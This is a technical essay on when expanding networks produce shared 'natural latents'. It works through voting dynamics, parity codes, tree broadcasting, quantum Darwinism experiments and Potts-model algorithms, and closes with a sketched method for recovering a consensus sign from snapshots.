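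Random walks can make up for a lack of contacts. In two-sample voting, each voter polls two random contacts and switches only if both hold the opposite opinion. *Fast plurality consensus in regular expanders* (Cooper, Radzik and colleagues, 2018) also lets voters poll those they reach by random walks of ℓ steps, which replaces λ/d by (λ/d)^ℓ. With three contacts per voter, 50 steps reduce this ratio from 0.943 to 0.053. This lowers the required lead, so here fast graph mixing directly improves the reading.

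The consensus under these rules reveals the initial leader unless the race was very close. Among a million voters who all know each other, the randomness of best-of-three polling shifts the lead by about 1,000 votes per round. By a normal approximation, a party that starts 1,000 votes ahead wins about 87 per cent of the time, and one that starts 2,000 ahead about 99 per cent. If coin flips decide the starting opinions, the initial leader wins about 77 per cent of the time. Learning who won then gives one bit of information in total, but only about 0.22 bits about who led at the start.

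### Copying one contact

In the voter model, also called pull voting, each voter occasionally copies the opinion of one random contact. If everyone has the same number of contacts, opinion A is as likely to gain a vote as to lose one, whatever the current split. A's expected share therefore stays constant, so its probability of winning equals its initial share. Cooper and colleagues note that if voters have different numbers of contacts, this probability is the share of all link ends that belong to A's initial supporters.

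We can trace any opinion back to the contact it came from, then to that contact's source, and so on. This trail is a random walk. When two trails meet, they merge. Once all the trails have merged, consensus is certain because everyone holds the starting opinion of the same voter.

Such merging is slow even on expanders. A walker's position soon depends little on where it started, but two walkers in a population of n still need on the order of n steps to meet. Avena, Capannoli and colleagues (2025), in *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks*, list consensus times of order n² on a cycle, n log n on a two-dimensional torus and n on random regular networks, so expansion saves only a logarithmic factor compared with the torus. If each voter copies a contact once a day on average, the constants they give imply that a million voters with three contacts each, starting evenly split between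 two opinions, would take about 1.4 million days to reach consensus.

This consensus is perfectly readable but reveals very little about the past. If coin flips decide the starting opinions, the winning opinion gives less than a millionth of a bit of information about all of them together.

A small change to the rule preserves much more information about the starting opinions. Opinions lie on a scale from 1 to k, and a voter who consults a contact moves one step towards the contact's opinion. Cooper, Radzik and Shiraga (2024) proved in *Discrete Incremental Voting on Expanders* that on regular expanders with kλ/d close to zero, the final opinion is almost always the starting average, rounded up or down. If the average is 3.3, for example, everyone ends at 3 about 70 per cent of the time and at 4 about 30 per cent of the time. On a long path, however, some starting arrangements of opinions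 0, 1 and 2 give all three a real chance of winning.

### Reading by walking

A pollster can also measure opinions that aren't changing, by following a random walk and recording the opinion of each voter along the way. Gillman showed in 1993 that on an expander, the share of B supporters on such a walk is close to their share of the population. Rao and Regev (2017), in *A Sharp Tail Bound for the Expander Random Sampler*, sharpened his bound for the case where B's share μ is not too large. For a walk of t steps from a random voter, the probability that the count differs from μt by more than a fraction δ, for δ up to 1, is at most about

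exp(−c δ²(1 − λ/d) μt)

for some constant c. This resembles the Chernoff bound for independent samples, with the spectral gap as the price of walking. The size of the population doesn't appear.

A poll of 1,000 independently chosen voters in a close race has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Successive opinions on a walk can resemble each other, so a walk on the random network with three contacts may need more steps than the poll has voters, but at most about 34 times as many. A walk of 34,000 steps is therefore as accurate as the poll, however large the population and however the opinions are arranged. On the million-voter torus, the same guarantee could require about 200 million steps, far more than the million interviews needed to ask everyone.

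The walk works because its route doesn't depend on the opinions. Polling everyone in a ball around a voter doesn't guarantee a representative sample. With three contacts per voter, a ball of radius 12 contains at most 12,286 people. If an adversary gives all of them opinion B and everyone else opinion A, the voter at the centre sees only B supporters in the ball, although almost 99 per cent of the population supports A. A walk from the centre moves outwards in about two of every three steps, so it usually leaves the ball after about 36 steps.

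For an arbitrary pattern of opinions, most long walks reveal which opinion leads, but some compact districts may not. Strong redundancy over every district requires an assumption about how the opinions arose, such as that they come from the Ising equilibrium or from enough rounds of averaging.

Expansion also makes it easier to verify a consensus. *Swap cosystolic expansion* (2023) proves that if few links join people who disagree, nearly everyone must hold the same opinion. On a random network where each person has four contacts, if 1 per cent of links join people who disagree, at least 92 per cent of people hold the same opinion.

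### The majority illusion

Voters who look only at their own contacts may misjudge the whole population. Lerman, Yan and Wu (2015), in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks*, measured how often this can happen. They built networks of 10,000 people in which a few had a great many contacts, gave 5 per cent of people a trait, and then shifted the trait towards the best-connected people. In the most uneven networks, 60 to 80 per cent of people could then find the trait in a majority of their contacts. In a real network of links between political blogs, 60 to 70 per cent could find such a majority when 20 per cent had the trait. The illusion was strongest when well-connected people had mostly poorly connected contacts, and much weaker in random networks where people's numbers of contacts varied less.

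Lerman and colleagues ran these experiments on real and artificial networks, but they chose which nodes had each trait. The figures therefore show what is possible on a network, and real opinions may correlate less strongly with popularity.

Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues (2026) studied the probability that most people in a network are wrong about which opinion the majority holds in *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks*. When opinions are independent and evenly random, this probability tends to zero as the networks they studied grow. When opinions depend on how many contacts each person has, it still tends to zero if links join pairs at random, but it can tend to one in networks where some people have very many contacts.

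Giving everyone the same number of contacts limits the illusion but doesn't rule it out. A voter is misled only if more than half of their contacts are in the minority, and the minority has a limited number of links. A 20 per cent minority therefore always misleads fewer than 40 per cent of voters on a regular network. Expansion tightens this limit if people have enough contacts. Zehmakan's bound on the next round of majority dynamics also bounds how many people currently see a false majority. On a random network with 101 contacts per voter, a 20 per cent minority can mislead at most about 12.5 per cent of voters, wherever its members are placed.

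Short distances alone don't give this protection, because a network with a few hubs can lack bottlenecks. A random walk visits people in proportion to their number of contacts, so an average taken along the walk gives hubs extra weight. A pollster who knows how many contacts each person has can correct for this, but in the voter model the same weighting affects which opinion wins.

### Does a consensus preserve anything?

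Once every voter agrees, the winner's name is an exact natural latent, because any voter reveals it and the districts share no other information. This holds even when the districts are two halves of an expander, which in the Ising model can share thousands of bits beyond the sign. Consensus therefore solves the mediation problem, but it does so by erasing the differences between voters, so the winner's name may be a poor summary of anything that came before.

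The definition of a natural latent doesn't require it to describe the past, so the objection doesn't affect whether the latent exists. It does affect how useful the latent is, which we can test by treating the starting opinions as one part and the final opinions as the other. The winner determines the final opinions, so mediation is exact. Redundancy then depends on whether the starting opinions determine the winner. Under majority dynamics they do, because the process is deterministic, so whenever the outcome is unanimous the winner is an exact natural latent between start and finish. In the voter model with a nearly even start, knowing every starting opinion still leaves almost a full bit of uncertainty about the winner.

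Even when the starting opinions determine the winner, the outcome may depend on only a few of them. Mossel and colleagues describe a network of many five-person groups, with everyone also linked to the same four hubs. Suppose each person initially supports A with probability 75 per cent. With probability 1 in 256, all four hubs start with B. The groups with at least one B supporter, about 76 per cent of them, then switch to B in the first round and stay there. B ends up with a large, stable majority, although three-quarters of the population began with A. Mossel and colleagues also cite Berger's construction of networks of any size in which 18 or fewer people can impose their opinion on everyone.

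Mossel and colleagues proved that the probability of this happening approaches zero as the network grows, if every voter shares their exact role in the network with a growing number of others. The final majority then almost always matches the party that voters initially tended to favour, under majority dynamics and many similar rules. Perfectly symmetric expanders satisfy this condition, but large random networks typically have no two voters with the same role. For random networks, the evidence linking the consensus to the starting majority therefore comes from the results about initial leads.

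## Counterexamples: expanding systems that hide their global state

In the Ising model and under all the voting rules described so far, contacts tend to become alike. Influence can travel just as fast when contacts are related in some other way, but then the state of the whole may not show up in any region.

Suppose a million voters each flip a fair coin to choose between parties A and B. Whether the number of A supporters is odd or even depends on every vote, since changing any one vote changes the answer. But someone who knows 999,999 of the votes still has no evidence about it.

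### Natural latents in a parity code

Voters become dependent on one another if some rule fixes such parities. We write xᵢ = 1 if voter i supports A and xᵢ = 0 if voter i supports B, and do all sums modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. A linear code is the set of patterns x that satisfy Mx = 0, where M is a matrix of zeros and ones called the check matrix. Each row of M specifies a group of voters that must contain an even number of A supporters. We assume every pattern in the code is equally likely.

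Now split the voters into two groups, S and T, and split the columns of M in the same way. The rule becomes M_S x_S + M_T x_T = 0. Modulo 2, adding is the same as subtracting, so

M_S x_S = M_T x_T.

We call this common value Λ. We can compute Λ from all the opinions in S using the left side, or from all those in T using the right side, so redundancy is exact. Mediation is also exact because, given Λ, any x_S with M_S x_S = Λ can occur with any x_T with M_T x_T = Λ, and all these combinations are equally likely.

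Λ is therefore an exact natural latent over the two groups. Its possible values are the vectors that we can build both from the columns of M_S and from the columns of M_T. They are equally likely, so Λ carries

rank(M_S) + rank(M_T) − rank(M) bits,

which is also the mutual information between S and T.

The repetition code, which is the Ising model with unlimited conformity, has one row for each link in a network, and each row requires the two linked voters to agree. Take three voters in a line, with voters 1 and 2 in S and voter 3 in T. The rows give M_S x_S = (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and M_T x_T = (0, x₃), so Λ consists of a zero and the opinion that all three voters share. For any connected network of n voters, M_S, M_T and the full matrix have ranks |S|, |T| and n − 1, so Λ carries exactly one bit for every split, on a grid as well as on an expander.

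Under other rules, the latent depends on how we split the voters. Suppose four voters obey the single rule x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 0. If we compare voters 1 and 2 with voters 3 and 4, the latent is x₁ + x₂, which shows whether the first two voters disagree. If we compare voters 1 and 3 with voters 2 and 4, it is x₁ + x₃. These two latents are independent, so someone who finds one learns nothing about the other.

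With three parts, there may be no natural latent. Let the parts be voter 1, voter 2, and voters 3 and 4 together. Voters 1 and 2 are independent, so a variable that each of them determines must be a constant. But a constant doesn't mediate, because voters 1 and 2 together determine whether voters 3 and 4 disagree.

### Codes on expanders

In a larger example, the bits are on the links of a network. Each link is active or silent, every voter has an even number of active links, and all patterns that satisfy this rule are equally likely. We divide the voters into two connected halves, S and T. The first part of the system consists of all links that touch S, and the second consists of the links inside T.

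For each voter in T who has contacts in S, the number of active links to S and the number of active links inside T add up to an even number, so the two counts are either both odd or both even. Each part determines one of the counts. The natural latent is the list of these shared parities, with one entry for each such voter. The entries must sum to an even number, because every active link inside T adds to two voters' counts, but they are otherwise free. The latent therefore carries one bit less than the number of voters in T who have contacts in S.

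If we cut the million-voter grid down the middle, the latent has 999 bits. In the random network with four contacts per voter, at least 134,000 links connect any two halves, so at least 33,500 members of T have a contact in S. The latent there has more than 33,000 bits, and a different split gives a different list of bits. Both networks have an exact natural latent, but it is far larger on the expander.

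Small regions of the same expander share no information if they are far enough apart. If we add up the rule over any group of voters, the number of active links leaving the group must be even, and all the constraints on the pattern have this form. Two small regions can therefore be dependent only if together they contain every link that leaves some connected group, with some of those links in each region. A group of up to half the voters has at least 0.268 outgoing links per member, so two regions with m links in total can surround only groups of fewer than 4m voters. Regions more than 4m steps apart are therefore exactly independent. If we fix the size of two randomly placed regions and let the network grow, the distance between them eventually exceeds this limit.

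The pattern still satisfies weak redundancy, because the other links of either voter determine whether a given link is active. But if we drop all the links in a loop, we can't recover them, because switching every link in the loop breaks no rule. In 1996, Michael Sipser and Daniel Spielman introduced expander codes, which survive much larger losses. In one version, each voter's d links must form a pattern from an approved list. The list is closed under addition, and any two patterns on it differ in at least δ₀d places.

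Suppose two permitted patterns for the whole network differ on some links, and let W be the set of voters at the ends of those links. Every member of W has at least δ₀d differing links, all of which lead to other members of W. By the expander mixing lemma, members of W have an average of at most d|W|/n + λ links inside W. So |W|/n is at least δ₀ − λ/d, and the two patterns differ on at least a fraction δ₀(δ₀ − λ/d) of all links.

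Suppose a million voters have 256 contacts each, and the approved list comes from a standard error-correcting code of that length, for which δ₀ is 38/256. The code imposes 125 rules per voter on 128 links per voter, which leaves at least three free bits per voter, or three million in total. In a random network, λ/d is about 0.125, and any two permitted patterns differ in at least about 450,000 of the 128 million links. We can therefore drop any 400,000 links and still recover the entire pattern from the rest.

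This also shows how large the natural latent can be. If we divide the links into 320 parts of 400,000 each, the parts together hold at least three million bits, so on average a part holds at least 9,000. The rest of the network determines all of a part's bits, so the natural latent between a part and the rest is everything in that part. Its size grows in proportion to the population, and it is different for every part.

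In Wentworth's resampling process, redrawing a link given all the others always restores its value, so all three million bits survive forever. The redundant information under that definition can therefore be proportional to the size of the system. Real populations seldom obey exact parity rules, so these codes are not models of opinion, but they are counterexamples to the claim that expansion alone produces a small latent that every region reveals.

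### Broadcasting on trees

Noise can also hide a global fact. Suppose one person starts a rumour that is equally likely to favour A or B. They tell b people, each of whom tells b more, and so on for r generations. Each person's retelling matches the version that person heard with probability (1 + θ)/2, so θ is the correlation between the two versions. With b = 2, θ = 0.8 and r = 20, each retelling is accurate 90 per cent of the time, and the last generation has 1,048,576 people.

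The correlation between the version held by one person in the last generation and the original rumour is θ²⁰, or about 0.01. Such a person has the original version 50.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

All the people in the last generation together do much better. Let each of their versions count as +1 or −1. Given the original rumour, the expected total has size (bθ)^r. If their errors were independent, the total would fluctuate by about b^(r/2), so the signal-to-noise ratio would be (bθ²)^(r/2), which grows with r when bθ² > 1. Errors made early in the tree are passed on to many people, which keeps the ratio bounded, but it still doesn't shrink to zero when bθ² > 1. The boundary bθ² = 1 is called the Kesten–Stigum threshold, after the mathematicians Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum. For a message with two equally likely values, no method can recover anything from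 a very distant generation when bθ² is below 1.

In the example, bθ² is 1.28. The correlations for the total over different groups follow from adding up the correlations between pairs of people:

| Group in the last generation | Correlation with the original rumour |
|---|---|
| One person | 0.01 |
| 1,024 people descended from one person in generation 10 | 0.07 |
| 1,024 people, one from each such family | 0.33 |
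| 8,192 people, one from each family of 128 | 0.57 |
| Everyone | 0.66 |

As in the Ising model, scattered groups are more informative than compact ones. A family of 1,024 people can provide no more information than its common ancestor's version, which provides less than 0.01 bits. A scattered group of 8,192 is nearly as informative as the whole generation, which has room for 128 such groups.

However, none of these groups determines the original rumour. The best guess from the whole generation is right at least 72 per cent of the time, but all the evidence passes through the first two listeners, and even a guess based on both of their versions would be right only 90 per cent of the time. At least 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the original rumour therefore remain. If the two parts are the first listener's descendants and the second listener's descendants, the original rumour mediates exactly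 between them but fails the redundancy condition.

The Ising model on a tree whose outer edge is not forced is the same process, with θ = tanh β. The earlier threshold for order is bθ = 1, but typical opinions at a distant edge reveal the centre's opinion only when bθ² > 1. With three contacts per voter, b is 2 and the thresholds are β = 0.549 and β = 0.881. Between these values, forcing the edge affects the centre's opinion, but a typical distant ring on the tree reveals almost nothing about it.

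A finite tree isn't an expander, because cutting one link at the root separates about half of it. But a tree does model how information first spreads outwards from a point in an expander, before paths meet again. When paths meet again in a random network, they let regions influence each other in a way that the branches of a tree cannot.

### Networks with no majority to read

Antiferromagnets reverse the Ising rule, so contacts tend to disagree. If every link joins a town voter to a country voter, swapping the party labels in the country turns the model into the ordinary Ising model, and the global bit is whether the town mostly supports A. But a typical random regular network has many odd-length loops, and the voters around such a loop can't all disagree with their neighbours. No relabelling of the voters then gives the ordinary Ising model, and the national vote stays close to even.

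In a spin glass, each link favours agreement or disagreement at random. Physicists predict that on a random network with k contacts per voter, a glassy state sets in when (k − 1) tanh² β exceeds 1, which is again the Kesten–Stigum condition. They expect this state to have many phases that no simple symmetry connects. Each district might still indicate which phase the network is in, but a pollster couldn't identify it by counting votes and would need to know what each phase looks like.

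A disguised version of the Ising model shows the difference. In this version, a randomly chosen half of the spins have their signs flipped. Flipping them doesn't change how much information a group of spins contains, so the sign of the original magnetization is still a good natural latent for small groups when coupling is strong. But an observer who doesn't know which spins were flipped will see an average near zero everywhere.

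### Quantum Darwinism and encoding

Physicists have studied how the same laws produce both visible and hidden facts in quantum systems. A measured object leaves traces in its surroundings, such as scattered light, and observers learn about it from those traces. According to quantum Darwinism, a theory developed by Wojciech Zurek and colleagues, observers can read different fragments of the environment and reach the same conclusion because many small fragments each carry the same information about the object. Only information about certain stable states, called pointer states, is copied this widely.

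The standard measure is the quantum mutual information between a system S and a fragment F of its environment,

I(S:F) = H_S + H_F − H_SF,

where H is the von Neumann entropy, the quantum version of ordinary entropy. Suppose the system is a single qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, with one bit of entropy. Under quantum Darwinism, I(S:F) rises to one bit for a small fragment and stays there as the fragment grows. It reaches two bits only when the fragment includes almost the whole environment. Under encoding, the opposite pattern, a fragment with less than half the environment reveals nothing, and one with more than half gives both bits.

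We should expect encoding in a state chosen at random. In *The rise and fall of redundancy in decoherence and quantum Darwinism*, Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak (2012) point out that in almost all possible states of a large system, an observer must capture half the environment to learn anything about a given part. Information is copied to many places only when the starting state and the interactions are both special.

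### Copying and scrambling on a growing tree

Benoît Ferté and Xiangyu Cao built models that move from one pattern to the other on an expanding tree. In *Solvable model of quantum Darwinism-encoding transitions* (2024), one qubit enters at the root. At each branching, an operation copies only one of the qubit's properties, the z-component, onto a fresh qubit. With probability p, each edge also applies a random operation from the Clifford group, a class of quantum operations that can interchange the x-, y- and z-components. These interchanges disrupt the copying.

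When p is below 3/5, any fixed fraction of the final qubits, however small, reveals one classical bit about the input. When p is above 3/4, a fraction below one half reveals nothing. Between these values, each random tree follows one pattern or the other. At p = 0.7, Ferté and Cao's formula gives a 44 per cent chance that small fractions reveal the bit. Every tree in the model branches equally fast, so the rate of expansion can't explain the difference.

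Clifford operations make the model solvable, but they allow only whole bits of information. A second paper, *Quantum Darwinism-encoding transitions on expanding trees* (2024), replaces them with a rotation by an angle Jπ/2 on every edge, where J runs from 0 to 1. In one version all the rotations have the same direction, and in the other each direction is random. Ferté and Cao found three phases:

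| Phase | Same direction | Random directions | What a small fraction of the qubits reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinism | J below about 0.35 | J below about 0.375 | One full bit |
| Intermediate | J from about 0.35 to 0.5 | J from about 0.375 to 0.5 | Part of a bit |
| Encoding | J above 0.5 | J above 0.5 | Nothing |

The boundary at 0.5 is exact, and the others are numerical estimates. Once the tree is large, the amount of information in each phase doesn't depend on the size of the fraction, provided the fraction is spread evenly over the branches.

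Each rotation multiplies the z-component by c = cos(Jπ/2), so a single qubit's correlation with the input shrinks by a factor of c per generation. For a large group of qubits that together carry very little information, each added generation multiplies the mean square of the signal by 2c². The signal dies out when 2c² is below 1 and otherwise grows until other effects limit it, which puts the boundary at 2c² = 1, or J = 0.5. This is the Kesten–Stigum condition with b = 2 and c in place of θ. The rumour example, with θ = 0.8, corresponds to J of about 0.41, in the intermediate phase.

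Even in the Darwinism phase, if Alice prepares the input in one of two pointer states and Bob measures a fraction of the output, he can't always be certain which state she chose. The "full bit" refers to how completely Bob's measurement fixes the state of a reference qubit entangled with the input, but the direction of that state varies a little. Strong redundancy in Wentworth and Lorell's sense is therefore a stricter requirement than a full bit in this sense.

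The number of good copies also grows more slowly than the system. At J = 0.2, well inside the Darwinism phase, Ferté and Cao estimate that an environment of 1,000 qubits has about five fragments that each reveal at least 80 per cent of the bit. An environment of 100,000 qubits has about 256, or about 30 if each fragment must reveal 90 per cent.

An observer who measures only the total spin of a fraction of the tree, which is like counting votes, learns less than one who looks at every qubit. The boundary at J = 0.5 stays in place, but the Darwinism phase disappears. For small J the loss is tiny, roughly (7/4)(Jπ/2)⁴ on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.001 at J = 0.1.

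Ferté and Cao attribute this loss to the shape of the tree. After the first branching, the two halves never interact again, so they can amplify opposite values and cancel each other out in the total. In a network with loops, the two halves would meet along a domain wall, which is harder to sustain in a larger system, so such conflicts should be much rarer. Their earlier paper also suggests that a Darwinism phase may be hard to establish on an ordinary lattice, where information spreads slowly, and that an expanding geometry could be necessary. Both remarks support the counter-argument, but neither has been proved.

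### How an environment loses its copies

Copies can also disappear after they have formed. Riedel and colleagues simulated one qubit in an environment of 16 spins. The qubit interacted with every spin, and the spins interacted with one another about a hundred times more weakly. By time 10, in the model's units, the first few spins in a fragment gave nearly all the classical information about the qubit, and further spins only repeated it.

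By time 150, the weak interactions among the spins had begun to destroy this agreement. By time 500, an observer needed almost half the environment to learn anything. Riedel and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in very large environments. The information is still in the environment, but it now lies in relations between the spins. Riedel and colleagues compare this to a pair of playing cards, where looking at one card tells you nothing about whether both have the same suit. Whether the suits match is a parity-like fact, similar to those in the four-voter example.

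Riedel and colleagues call the interactions within the environment "mixing", which is different from both graph mixing and chain mixing. All pairs of spins in the model interact directly, so no two are more than one hop apart. The environment still lost its copies, so short distances aren't enough to keep a fact redundant. Without the interactions inside the environment, the copies would have lasted forever. Photons scarcely affect one another, so Riedel and colleagues expect light to keep many records of a large molecule's position. They don't expect a dense nitrogen gas to do the same for a single argon atom.

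Interactions within the environment don't always prevent redundancy. *Modelling quantum measurement dynamics*, a 2026 study of particles that hop between sites, found more plateau-like curves for some parameter values, including some where the environment's particles interacted. But the plateau never fully formed, even without these interactions.

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Relevance between Information scrambling and quantum Darwinism*, applied an existing measure of scrambling, the tripartite mutual information, to quantum Darwinism. It separates copying from hiding:

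I₃ = I(S:B) + I(S:C) − I(S:BC),

where B and C are two separate fragments. If B and C each hold the same information about S, the sum counts it twice and I₃ is positive. If only the two together reveal it, I₃ is negative. In their simulations of a qubit that collides in turn with five or six environment qubits, the plateau was sharpest when I₃ was at its highest.

The same formula works for ordinary bits. For three voters who always agree, I₃ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For three voters who vote by coin flip, conditioned on an even number of A votes, it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. If three parts have an exact natural latent, I₃ equals its entropy, so a negative I₃ means that no exact natural latent exists.

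### Laboratory tests

Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*, tested both copying and its disruption on a quantum processor. Their first experiment used two entangled qubits as the system and ten others as the environment. The environment qubits interacted with the system but not with one another. When the researchers measured a fragment of the environment and subtracted the number of ones from the number of zeros, the sign of the result matched the system's pointer state. Larger fragments indicated that state more clearly.

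The second experiment used one system qubit, four environment qubits and four more that disturbed the environment. A single parameter controlled both the copying and the disturbance. Near the setting where copying was perfect and the disturbance vanished, one environment qubit gave about one bit of information about the system. The information stayed at this plateau with two or three qubits, then rose to about 1.83 bits with all four, compared with a theoretical value of two. The plateau persisted for small departures from the ideal setting, so weak disturbance does not destroy the copies. The experiment had only four environment qubits, so it can't show how redundancy grows with network size.

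Doucet and Deffner (2026), in *From compatibility of measurements to exploring Quantum Darwinism on NISQ*, studied a still smaller model, with one system qubit and two environment qubits. In models of this type, lasting Darwinism requires that the environment's parts don't interact and that the system's own dynamics don't change its pointer states. A field of adjustable strength violates the second requirement. In simulations with 5,000 random combinations of starting states and measurements, readings of the two environment qubits were always compatible when the field was off. When it was on, essentially every combination showed some quantum incompatibility. Doucet and Deffner then ran circuits for the model on IBM and IonQ machines to test the hardware.

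### From quantum fragments to classical parts

The states that Zhu and colleagues prepared translate directly into natural latents. If we measure the system in its pointer states and measure each environment qubit, the qubit readings are independent given the pointer state, so mediation is exact. Redundancy then depends only on whether each fragment is large enough to identify the pointer state. But in this network the environment qubits interact only with the system, not with each other. The copies come from a common source, so these experiments are better evidence for natural latents in general than for the idea that expansion produces them.

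In quantum systems whose overall state is fully known, the information in a fragment and the information in the rest of the environment always add up to 2H_S. This symmetry gives half the environment its special role. Classical information has no such rule, so the role doesn't carry over to classical systems. In the expander code, for example, a part with 0.3 per cent of the links and the remaining 99.7 per cent hold very different amounts of information about the pattern.

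Classical scrambling also has requirements that quantum scrambling doesn't, such as unknown bits in the initial state. Suppose the first bit in a row is a message, and we repeatedly replace a random bit with the sum, modulo 2, of itself and another bit. If all the other bits start at zero, every bit is always either zero or a copy of the message. After long scrambling about half of them are copies, and an observer who knows which replacements took place can read the message from any one copy. If the other bits start as unknown coin flips, the observer typically needs nearly the whole row. If only some of them are unknown, the observer needs about as many bits as were unknown at the start, counting the message as one of them.

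## Computing the latent: algorithms and simulations

A natural latent can exist and still be hard to compute. Wentworth's remark that exact computation is #P-hard reflects the size of the sums involved. To learn what region X reveals about region Y, a program has to determine which states of X imply the same probabilities for Y. Each probability is a sum over all possible states of the variables outside X and Y. If X and Y are districts of 500 voters each in a population of a million, each sum has 2^999,000 terms. In a September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth added that even writing down the probabilities for one chunk of a system given another takes space exponential in the number of variables. He also noted that, by the Telephone Theorem, only exact constraints of the form f(X) = g(Y) survive at great distances, so a program can search for f and g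 by optimisation without evaluating the sums.

### Counting and sampling on expanders

For voters on a network, the hard sum is the normalising constant Z, but an approximation is usually good enough. With two parties, an efficient approximation exists whether or not the network is an expander. Narang (2026) notes in *The C-3PO Framework* that Jerrum and Sinclair found a method in 1993 that works for the Ising model on every network and at every β.

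Expansion matters more in the Potts model with three or more parties. In that model, when conformity is strong, approximating Z on general networks is "#BIS-hard", meaning at least as hard as estimating how many sets of vertices have no links among them in a network whose links all run between two sides. As of October 2026, researchers had neither found an efficient algorithm for that problem nor proved it NP-hard.

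Jenssen, Keevash and Perkins (2018), in *Algorithms for #BIS-hard problems on expander graphs*, gave efficient algorithms for expanders on which conformity is strong and no voter has more than Δ contacts. Let q be the number of parties and α the edge expansion, in outgoing links per member. In their convention each agreeing link multiplies a pattern's weight by e^β, which makes β twice as large as in the Ising examples. The argument has five steps:

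1. Some party almost certainly has an outright majority. If none does, each party's supporters form a group of at most n/2 voters, so at least αn/2 links join people who disagree. There are at most qⁿ such patterns, and their total weight relative to unanimity is at most qⁿe^(−βαn/2). This is negligible once β exceeds 2 ln(eq)/α.
2. Suppose A has the majority. Everyone else falls into connected clusters of dissenters. A cluster of t voters has at least αt links to A's supporters, so its weight is at most ((q − 1)e^(−αβ))ᵗ.
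3. At most (eΔ)ᵗ different clusters of size t contain a given voter. If β is large enough, the weights shrink faster than the number of clusters grows, and large clusters contribute almost nothing.
4. The logarithm of Z is therefore close to a sum over small clusters and small groups of touching clusters, called the cluster expansion. For a relative error of ε, the program can ignore everything larger than about ln(n/ε), and the number of remaining terms is polynomial in n/ε.
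5. To draw a sample, the program picks the majority party at random. It then goes through the voters in order and decides whether to place a cluster of dissenters at each one, using the same expansion to compute the probabilities.

On a grid the second step fails, because a square cluster of t voters has only about 4√t outgoing links. *Efficient sampling and counting algorithms for the Potts model on ℤᵈ* (2019) solves this problem by tracking nested boundaries, at least when the number of parties is large. Efficient algorithms therefore exist on grids too. Expansion mainly makes them simpler because, as Jenssen and colleagues explain, deviations from unanimity can be described directly instead of recursively.

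Their theorem also requires very strong conformity, with β at least (4 + 2 ln(qΔ))/α. For three parties and a random network with 100 contacts per voter, the spectral gap guarantees an α of about 40, so β must be at least about 0.385, whereas the ordered and disordered phases balance at only 0.028. At a β of 0.385, a voter whose contacts all agree dissents with probability about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a population of a million would be unanimous and any single voter would reveal the leader.

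Later papers made sampling faster or relaxed the conditions it requires. *Fast algorithms at low temperatures via Markov chains* (2019) gives an algorithm that draws a sample in O(n log(n/ε)) time, though it needs a somewhat larger β. *Fast mixing via polymers for random graphs with unbounded degree* (2021) removes the dependence on Δ. For regular networks, *Algorithms for the ferromagnetic Potts model on expanders* (2022) covers values of β much closer to the balance point, both above and below it.

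Narang went further and replaced expansion with the threshold rank k, a count of obstacles to mixing. On a regular network, k is the number of eigenvalues of the random-walk matrix above some fixed cutoff below 1. It equals one for a good expander and two for a pair of expanders joined by a few links. For sufficiently strong conformity, the running time is exp(O(k)) times a polynomial, which is practical for a handful of loosely joined expanders. On a grid, k is proportional to the population, so the bound is exponential in the population and too large to be useful.

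The algorithm of Jenssen and colleagues starts from a given list of unanimous patterns, so it does not find the latent itself. Narang's algorithm searches for its own reference patterns but requires all the links as input. Finding the latent from opinions alone requires a different method.

### Finding the sign from samples

Suppose the program has many snapshots of the population, each drawn independently from equilibrium, and no information about who talks to whom. The following procedure is an inference from the earlier sections, and not a published algorithm:

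1. Choose two small groups of voters, S and T, at random.
2. Look for a function f of the opinions in S that predicts some function g of the opinions in T.
3. Sort the snapshots by the value of f and test whether S and T are independent within each class.
4. Replace T with a new group and check whether the search returns the same f.

The simplest search in step 2 is linear. The program computes the covariance of every voter in S with every voter in T and applies singular value decomposition to the resulting matrix. This finds the weighted sum of opinions in S and the weighted sum in T with the largest covariance, then the next-best pair, and so on. The singular values are these covariances.

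In the random network with three contacts per voter and an Ising β of 0.6, a voter's average opinion is 0.685 when A leads and −0.685 when B leads. Any two distant voters therefore have a covariance of about 0.685², or 0.47. With 30 voters in each group, the matrix has one singular value of about 14, and the others are close to zero. A thousand snapshots are plenty, because the spurious singular values from sampling noise are then well below 1. The weights computed from the snapshots are equal, so f is a vote count.

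The sign of this count gives the wrong leader less than once in 100,000 snapshots. Among the snapshots with a positive count, the covariances between S and T are close to zero, so the independence test also succeeds. The test would fail for groups of several thousand because they share more than a bit of information beyond the sign.

The same search solves the disguised Ising model, in which half the voters have their signs flipped. Some covariances become −0.47, but the largest singular value stays the same, and the signs of the weights show which voters to reverse.

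Random groups work, without the program needing a map of distances, because most pairs of voters on an expander are about equally far apart. Only 1.2 per cent of the population is within 12 hops of a given voter. With two random groups of 30, even the closest pair of voters from different groups is usually about eight hops apart, and a path of that length transmits a correlation of about 0.001 once the sign is known.

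A random choice also works on the grid when correlations decay quickly. Two randomly scattered groups of 30 are about 24 steps apart at their closest, which is ample at β = 0.6. At the grid's threshold, correlations fall only as r^(−1/4) with distance r and are still about 0.15 at 500 steps, whereas each step along a path halves the correlation at the random network's threshold. When correlations decay slowly, what two groups share depends on where they are, so different choices of T can return different functions. The program then has to compare many pairs or learn the layout of the grid.

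In both networks, the sign shows up in the covariances only if A leads in some snapshots and B in others, but above the threshold a single population keeps the same leader for an exponentially long time. A program given data from only that population would find almost no covariance between distant voters and report that they share nothing. It needs data from many separate populations, or from a sampler that chooses the leader at random. Where mixing within a phase is fast, the sampler can simply flip a coin to pick a side, start every voter on that side, and wait for the fine details to settle.

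Some shared facts are not weighted sums, so the search in step 2 may need a more general target. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* supplies one. If Λ is a function of the two groups' opinions, the mediation error is

I(S; T | Λ) = I(S; T) + H(Λ) − I(S; Λ) − I(T; Λ),

and the two redundancy errors add up to

2H(Λ) − I(S; Λ) − I(T; Λ).

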